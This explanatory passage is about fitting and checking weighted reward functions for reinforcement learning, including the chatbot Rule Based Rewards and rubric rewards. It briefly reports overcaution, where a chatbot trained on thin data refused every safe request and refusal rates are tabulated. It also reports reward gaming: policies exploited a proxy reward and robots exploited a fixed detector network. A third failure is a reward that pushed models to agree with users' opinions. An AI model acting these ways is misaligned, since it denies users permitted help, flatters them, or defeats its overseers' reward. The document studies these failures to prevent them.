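P is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's. As long as the new policy keeps to situations and actions that the reference policy sometimes reaches, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least this amount. At r = 1 the penalty is zero, and the policy simply maximizes the proxy.

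A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. It takes the worst case only over weight vectors that satisfy the correlation condition. This rules out many implausible rewards, so the policy can be less cautious.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with an earlier method, ORPO, which maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits political cost. A reward of zero equals the reference policy's reward.

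| Task and method | True reward | Worst case over weights, proxy's features | Worst case over weights, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, ORPO | 16.9 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic, max-min over all rewards | 12.7 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic, max-min over weights | 16.5 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, ORPO | −1.0 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic, max-min over all rewards | 1.3 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
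| Pandemic, max-min over weights | 3.7 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Max-min over weights was the only method whose worst case beat the reference policy, and it gave up little or no true reward. When the worst case could include features missing from the proxy, its value fell below zero (last column), so the method depends on the feature list.

Part of the improvement comes from measuring departures better. Liu and colleagues also use a network to detect unfamiliar situations, but they keep training it as the policy changes. Training ORPO's network more halved the time its traffic policy spent in situations that the reference policy never reached. Tien and colleagues fixed their network in advance, which may explain why their robots could exploit it.

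Caution can reduce the gain in true reward. In a language-model task, max-min over all rewards gained 5.4 in true reward over the reference policy, compared with 8.3 for ORPO. The choice of r matters even more. In the traffic task, training with r = 0.3 raised the true reward from the reference policy's −1,004 to −750 on the original scale. Training with r = 0.1 lowered it to −1,428, because it guarded against rewards almost unrelated to the proxy. Training with r = 0.9 was too incautious and did nearly as badly, at −1,337. Nobody has a principled way to choose r without some labels from the true reward. Liu and colleagues picked the value with the best worst-case result, and recommend starting with a moderate one.

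The max-min choice may also be a lottery over actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two actions in which the worst-case return is proportional to min(x, 1 − x), where x is the probability of the first action. Always choosing the same action has a worst-case return of zero, while tossing a fair coin maximizes the worst-case return. A planner that considers only deterministic plans, as in the Lavaland experiments, would not find this lottery. However, the guarantee applies only to the average over coin tosses, so it may be of little use if the decision is made once.

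### When errors in the weights do no harm

An optimizer can't exploit an error in how the fit divides weight between features if it can't make those features vary more independently than they did in the training pairs. Suppose the planner receives N routes drawn from the same normal distribution as the training routes and picks the one with the highest fitted reward. On average, it obtains 98% of the achievable gain under the first fit and 93% under the second, whether N is ten or a million. Increasing N produces routes with higher fitted rewards, but because the features are normally distributed, the true reward rises in proportion. This guarantee no longer holds when the available routes change, for instance when a new toll road is fast but roundabout.

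In the limiting case, the features are perfectly collinear both in the training pairs and among the options, as with the five category probabilities of a chatbot reply. The individual weights are then unidentified, but this doesn't affect the choice of a single option.

Errors are also harmless if every plausible weight vector favors the same action. Suppose the optimizer can set each of the driver's two features anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the other. Any two positive weights then lead to (1, 1), so the fit of (0.95, 0.05) achieves the maximum true reward. The fit of (1.39, −0.39) leads to (1, −1), which has a true reward of zero. Only the sign of the second weight matters here, so a designer who knows it needs no more comparisons.

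With a finite list of options and a bounded feasible set of weights with flat sides, checking the set's corners is enough to tell whether one option is best throughout the set. The difference in reward between two options is linear in the weights, so an option that is best at every corner is also best everywhere inside. Even when no option is best at every corner, the possible loss may be small. For the driver whose weight on minutes lay between 1/4 and 2/3, choosing the route that saves 4 minutes and $3 instead of the one that saves 5 minutes and $2 loses at most 0.33 in reward. That loss occurs at a weight of 2/3, where the better route has a reward of 4.

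*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of actions. It looks for the smallest set of first actions that preserves the best achievable return for every weight vector with entries between −1 and 1, and shows that a finite list of test weights is enough to verify such a set. If the set contains a single action, the planner can take that action first without knowing the weights.

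Public policy seldom offers such clear cases, but it can come close. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions comparing overall results of a transplant system, such as fairness and deaths on the waiting list. They then optimized an allocation policy for the combined weights. It achieved 95% of the best value possible in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both figures use the elicited weights to measure value, so they can't reveal an error in those weights. The new policy was also better on nearly all the objectives, which is more reassuring because a policy that is better on every objective is preferable under any non-negative weights.

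The set of feasible policies will change with donor supply and medical practice. To keep the weights usable as it changes, Zilberstein and colleagues asked about hypothetical results that current policies may not be able to produce. Weights estimated only well enough to choose among today's policies could fail when a new policy trades waiting-list deaths against fairness at a different rate.

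## Checks to run before a fitted weight vector is optimized

A designer can detect many of these failures before optimizing anything by running seven checks, listed here from least to most effort. The first five need only a computer and the existing comparisons, the sixth needs new answers, and the seventh needs people to judge finished behavior. Weights that fail a check may still be good enough for a narrower set of options, so the designer doesn't always have to start over.

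### 1. Rank and smallest eigenvalue

The analyst puts the features on a common scale, averages xxᵀ over the n pairs to get S, where x is the difference in features between the two options in a pair, and computes the eigenvalues of S. The combination of weights along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a best-case standard error of √(4/(nλ)). If that error is as large as the weights themselves, and the combination affects which option the optimizer picks, the analyst should ask new questions that cover that direction before continuing. A low-rank S does no harm if the linear dependence among the features in the pairs also holds for every option the optimizer can choose.

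A standard software test for full rank is not enough, because it only compares λ with the computer's rounding error. For example, the five category probabilities of a chatbot reply sum to one, but if the data file stores them to two decimals, the stored values no longer sum to exactly one. The smallest eigenvalue is then about 0.000017 instead of zero, and the matrix passes the test. Even with 1,000 comparisons, the standard error in the corresponding direction is at least 15, whereas the weights in the earlier example lay between −4 and 4.

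Noisy features have the same effect on a larger scale. If a language model grades the replies, its random errors make two features look more independent than the properties they measure. The check also doesn't use people's answers, so it can't detect inconsistent answers or a feature the designer left out.

### 2. Separation

The linear program described earlier shows whether the answers are separable. If they are, the sizes and standard errors of the unpenalized weights are meaningless. Instead of optimizing those weights, the analyst should report the range of each trade-off ratio over the feasible set, such as 33 cents to $2 a minute for the driver who answered two questions. Answers that pass this check may still leave the weights poorly determined, because a single contradictory answer can be enough to make the fit finite.

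### 3. Simulated recovery

The analyst chooses a weight vector, simulates an answer to each of the actual pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, and refits the weights the same way as for the real answers, including any automatic choice of penalty. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how widely the refitted weights scatter around the chosen ones.

Suppose the true weights behind the 40 comparisons in the section on fitting methods are 2.94 and 0.41, a ratio of 7.3. Each pair differs in only one feature, so the failure rates can be calculated from binomial probabilities without simulation. In 36% of datasets, the option with more of feature 1 is preferred in all 20 comparisons that vary it, and the logistic fit has no finite solution. In 24%, the option with more of feature 2 is preferred in ten or fewer of its 20 comparisons, so the fitted weight for feature 2 is zero or negative. Firth's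 correction keeps the weights finite, but the refitted ratio is within a factor of two of the true one in only 45% of datasets. With 400 comparisons in the same proportions, this would rise to about 90%.

The result depends on the weights chosen, so the analyst should try several, including some that differ from the fitted weights in the direction the data determine least. The size of the weights also matters, because larger weights make simulated respondents answer more consistently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scaled their target rewards so that simulated respondents picked the better option with an average probability of 0.9. Weights fitted to a small dataset tend to be too large, so simulating from them alone would make people look more consistent than they are.

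Because the true weights are known, the analyst can also optimize each set of refitted weights and score the result under the true ones. In the time-and-distance example, the results average 81% of the achievable value. Work should stop if the average loss is more than the designer can accept. The simulated people always follow the model, so a good result shows only that the questions and the fitting method would work if real people did too.

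### 4. Bootstrap or posterior draws

To bootstrap the weights, the analyst draws n comparisons at random from the real answers, with replacement, refits the weights, and repeats this about a thousand times. If each person answered many questions, the analyst should resample people instead of single answers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If several pairs share a prompt, resampling prompts is safer for the same reason.

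Each answer is missing from about 37% of bootstrap resamples, so if one contradictory answer is all that prevents separation, more than a third of the unpenalized refits will have no finite solution. A penalty such as Firth's avoids this.

The analyst should report trade-off ratios with the better-determined weight in the denominator. For the 40 comparisons, resampling each type of question separately and applying Firth's correction puts the value of one unit of feature 2 between −0.10 and 0.51 units of feature 1 in 90% of the draws. The analyst should stop work if the optimizer's choice changes within the reported range and the change matters.

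A Bayesian analyst can report the same percentiles from posterior draws, but should compare them with percentiles from the prior. If the two ranges are almost the same, the answers provided little information about that ratio. This happened with the lava weight in inverse reward design.

Neither method varies the list of features. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does so for rewards that sum many grading criteria. It randomly splits the criteria in half and measures how similarly the two resulting rewards rank the same replies. Low similarity means the ranking depends heavily on which criteria the designer included. The bootstrap also keeps the model and the kinds of pairs fixed, so an error in either can produce a narrow range around the wrong ratio.

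### 5. Other curves, penalties and constraints

The next step is to refit the same answers with a probit curve, with a stronger and a weaker penalty, and with and without sign constraints. The designer should stop if refits that explain the answers about equally well lead the optimizer to importantly different options, but not just because the weights differ.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of loss can matter in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They fitted the weight on progress along the track to 1,429 comparisons that favored the faster lap, and held all the other weights fixed. The logistic loss gave a weight of 0.5, while their alternative, Soft-TAC, gave 7.0. Cars trained with the logistic-loss weight averaged 277.7 seconds a lap and left 11 laps incomplete, while cars trained with the Soft-TAC weight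 averaged 270.7 seconds and left about one incomplete.

With s as the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's, the Soft-TAC loss is

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ tanh(α w·sᵢ)

where α sets how sharply the loss responds to reward differences. The logistic loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so the pairs that progress predicted wrongly held its weight down. The Soft-TAC loss levels off at 2 per pair, so those pairs had little influence.

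The faster laps are a reason to prefer Soft-TAC in this case, but its weights contain less information about how consistently people choose. On the 40 comparisons, the loss falls as either weight grows, because each feature wins more than half of its comparisons. So both weights would grow without limit, and their ratio would depend on when the software stopped.

Changing the random seed can matter as much as changing the loss. Muslimani and colleagues also fitted eight weights to one person's 148 comparisons of simulated moon landings. Over ten seeds, landers trained on the logistic weights reached the pad 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. That is about the largest standard error possible for ten success rates with this average, so roughly half the runs must have succeeded almost every time and the rest almost never. The simulator's own reward gave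 100% success, so most of this variation probably came from the fitted weights. The Soft-TAC weights averaged 70%, which was not significantly better.

All the refits use the same answers and features, so they can agree and still be wrong. For example, an omitted feature distorts all of them.

### 6. New pairs in which correlated features move apart

Ordinary held-out pairs have the same correlations as the training pairs, so they test the fit mainly where it is already accurate. The analyst should look for pairs with a large xᵀS⁻¹x, which the existing data cover thinly, and ask people for their preferences on them.

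Suppose the true weights on time and distance saved are (0.5, 0.5) and the fit is (0.95, 0.05). If one route is a unit faster and a unit longer than the other, the fit predicts that the driver will choose the faster route 71% of the time, but the true probability is 50%. With about 30 answers to this comparison, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the error. With ordinary held-out pairs, the same power would take roughly 700 answers.

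Optimization should not go ahead if the predicted probabilities are clearly worse on the new pairs than on the old ones. The new answers should then be added to the training data, because they supply information the fit lacked, and repeating the check requires fresh pairs. The check can only separate features that the designer has listed, in options that the designer can construct.

### 7. Behavior under several plausible weight vectors

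The last check is to optimize several weight vectors that fit the data about equally well, using the same optimizer and effort as in the final run. If each one requires training a policy, the designer may be able to run only three: the fitted vector and one on either side of it along the direction the data determine least.

Suppose the fit to the driver's 100 answers is (0.5, 0.5). The vectors (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) are then each about one standard error away. As in the previous section, the optimizer may pick any feature vector of length one. The table shows how the option it picks for each weight vector scores under all three.

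| Weights used for scoring | Option chosen under (0.95, 0.05) | Option chosen under (0.5, 0.5) | Option chosen under (0.05, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| (0.05, 0.95) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The middle option scores 0.71 under all three sets of weights, while either of the others could lose almost 90% of the achievable value. People should then compare the three options without knowing which weights produced them. If they prefer an option other than the one that scores highest under the fitted weights, or object to all three, the designer shouldn't use the fitted weights.

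This is the only one of the seven checks that can easily reveal a missing feature, because people see the whole behavior instead of a list of numbers. But they can judge only what is visible in the situations the designer tried.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

When people rank several behaviors, the designer can summarize how well a reward function agrees with them in a single number. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this purpose. Soft-TAC is a smooth version of it, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to score their fitted rewards. The formula is

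(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs the people and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the people's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a self-driving car receives a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer staying parked. If they agree with the reward on the other five pairs among these four options, Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious the one disagreement is. A planner choosing between the risky policy and staying parked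 would accept a 10% chance of a crash.

The score also depends on which behaviors people rank. In the driver's example, if people rank routes by the true reward, the fit of (0.95, 0.05) has a coefficient of 0.87 over routes like those in the training pairs, but 0.53 over routes on which time and distance vary independently. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends ranking qualitatively different behaviors, and obtained them from partly trained agents. As few as 12 behaviors may be enough for a rough check. Across 54 reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty environment, scores from 12 behaviors had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and using 25 behaviors raised this to 0.93. Telling two similar weight vectors apart would probably take more.

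The coefficient helped people choose and tune rewards in two small studies. In the first, 11 practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without it and 93% of the time with it. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error. In the second, Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners set the eight moon-landing weights by hand. Craft trained with those weights reached the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% of the time for the five who didn't. Those who saw it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

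Multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. This is convenient when the reward is used alone, but when the reward is added to other terms, a wrong scale is a serious error that the coefficient cannot detect.

### Rule Based Rewards, check by check

The chatbot reward of Mu and colleagues adds a weighted sum of graded features to the score of an existing reward model. It has separate weights for three types of request, with 20 features for requests the chatbot should refuse briefly, 23 for sensitive requests such as those about self-harm, and 18 for requests it should answer.

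The dataset had about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic replies each. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the replies were an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as judgmental language, and a reply with disallowed content. Choosing the faults at random helps with the first check because it keeps the corresponding features from always occurring together.

The data still can't determine every weight. The five class probabilities in each set sum to one, so the difference vectors span at most 19, 22 and 17 dimensions. Adding the same constant to all five class weights leaves the rankings unchanged, and only weight decay determines that constant. Two features are also probably close to collinear. The class for replies with disallowed content depends only on the graded property "disallowed content", which is also a feature. The penalty for such content is then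 split between two weights, and either one alone would understate it.

Simulated recovery would also show that the fit can miss how far apart the intended weights are. Suppose the grader's class probabilities are always 0 or 1, the existing reward model scores all replies equally, and the fit uses only the class features. The written policy ranks ideal replies first, then replies with minor faults of style, then unacceptable or illogical ones, and disallowed content last. With a very small weight decay, the hinge loss gives these five classes weights of 1.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −1.4 for any intended weights in that order. The rankings are the same whether disallowed content is meant to be slightly worse than a judgmental refusal or far worse.

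The scale of the fitted weights depends on the existing reward model. The fit requires the better reply's total reward to exceed the worse one's by at least 1, so the weighted sum must be large enough to outweigh the model's mistakes. Suppose the model scores a reply with disallowed content 3 points above an ideal refusal. The hand-set weights of 1 and −1 give the refusal an advantage of only 2, so the disallowed reply's total is still higher by 1. Multiplying the weights by 10 puts the refusal ahead by 17 without changing any trade-off ratio. Weights fitted with one reward model may therefore be too small or too large for another, and any rank-agreement score should use the total reward.

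Before training the chatbot, Mu and colleagues counted how often the total reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one on held-out prompts. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for brief refusals, 0.5% for sensitive requests and 1.5% for requests to answer. With the smallest grader, the figures were 5%, 23% and 33%, so most of the errors came from poorly measured features.

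This test is useful but limited. The held-out replies were generated the same way as the training replies, so the test did not deliberately separate correlated features. Mu and colleagues also chose the weight decay on this test set. They counted only comparisons that included an ideal reply, so the error rate doesn't show whether the reward ranked a judgmental refusal above a reply with disallowed content. The finding that about 300 prompts per type of request were enough is based on the same error rate, so it applies to ranking, not to recovery of the weights.

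In the human-labeled baseline of Mu and colleagues, only a third of the reply sets for safe requests included a low-ranked refusal. With such thin coverage, the first chatbot trained on these data refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons. They then substituted a refusal for one flawed reply in every set for a safe request and trained the baseline again.

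The table gives the final results for the largest chatbots. "Safe" is the share of replies without disallowed content, and "answered" is the share of safe requests that the chatbot did not refuse.

| Training data or reward | Safe, human labels | Answered, human labels | Safe, automated | Answered, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
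| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

In the human evaluation, the model trained with rule-based rewards scored 2.7 percentage points lower on safety than the human-labeled baseline but answered 12.3 percentage points more of the safe requests. The evaluators were members of the research team but did not know which chatbot had written each reply. The automated measures used the same grader as the reward, so a grader error could affect both training and evaluation.

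The comparison with hand-set weights serves as the fifth and seventh checks. Mu and colleagues ran it on a medium-sized chatbot. (The two relevant column headings in their appendix appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow the paper's text.)

| Weights | Safe | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set, multiplied by 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% |

The model answered more safe requests and produced the ideal refusal style most often with the fitted weights, but its replies were safer with the larger hand-set weights. The ranking data can't determine which weights are better, because that depends on how many needless refusals the designer would accept to prevent one unsafe reply.

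### Learned weights for longer rubrics

Later work applies the same idea to longer lists of criteria, usually called rubrics. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 criteria. Many of the behaviors these criteria describe rarely or never occurred in the paper's experiments, so it reduced the list to an active set of 89 before fitting linear weights to a language model's rankings. The smaller set makes the weights easier to estimate, but the reward won't account for the omitted behaviors if training later produces them.

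Gaebler and colleagues used the fitted weights to find a fault in the reward, which gave models an incentive to agree with users' stated opinions. Penalizing that behavior made the trained models much less sensitive to those opinions, including on topics absent from training. They also compared the fitted reward with established neural reward models. On prompts about helpfulness and harm, two of its three versions agreed with those models about as often as the models agreed with each other, but agreement was lower elsewhere. In each version, the same language model graded the criteria and ranked the replies, so its errors could affect the features and the labels together.

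A rubric weight also means little without knowing which judge scores the criterion. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's gain as its average score on replies that meet it minus its average score on replies that don't. Meeting the criterion raises the expected reward by its weight times its gain. With one small judge model, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. At equal weights, a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the mean counts about 2.5 times as much as one with a gain one standard deviation below it. An analyst should multiply each weight by its criterion's gain before comparing the importance of criteria, and should refit the weights after changing the judge.

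Rescaling every criterion to the same gain isn't a reliable solution. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of reply groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) derives weights by having a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time, and reports up to 5.79% better accuracy at predicting preferences than with equal weights. As in the kidney survey, the comparisons are between the criteria themselves, so they don't show which reply someone would choose when two criteria conflict. The procedure also revises inconsistent comparisons, which removes a sign that the judgments may be unreliable.

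*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) starts from weights assigned by a language model and adjusts them so that they rank past attempts at coding tasks correctly, even when the judge's scores are deliberately changed. An analyst can add a similar test to the fifth check by perturbing the features and refitting the weights. The perturbations must differ between options, because a shift common to all options cancels when they are compared.

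*JudgeProfile* (2026) fits 87 weights to judgments of replies, keeps the six largest in absolute value, and refits them. On three models, the refitted weights predicted held-out labels 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points better than giving the judge the same six attributes as written criteria. This supports fitting weights for prediction, but the six selected attributes aren't necessarily the ones that matter most, because a large effect can be split among correlated attributes, leaving each with a small weight.

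Sometimes the choice of weights hardly affects the result. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models to act safely as agents, once with fixed weights and once with weights the judge generated for each task. The fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point. If the seventh check gives a similar result, a designer has little reason to collect more comparisons for those tasks.

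A weighted sum can also be the wrong kind of reward, whatever its weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reply can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. For example, if the critical criterion has weight 5 and six easy ones have weight 1 each, a reply that meets only the easy ones scores 6, while a reply that meets only the critical one scores 5. One alternative the paper considers is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if a reply meets every criterion in it.

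*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly chosen criteria during training, so the model has to do well under many weight vectors instead of one. Repeated criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria express the same requirement and each drops out 30% of the time, the requirement disappears only 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole.
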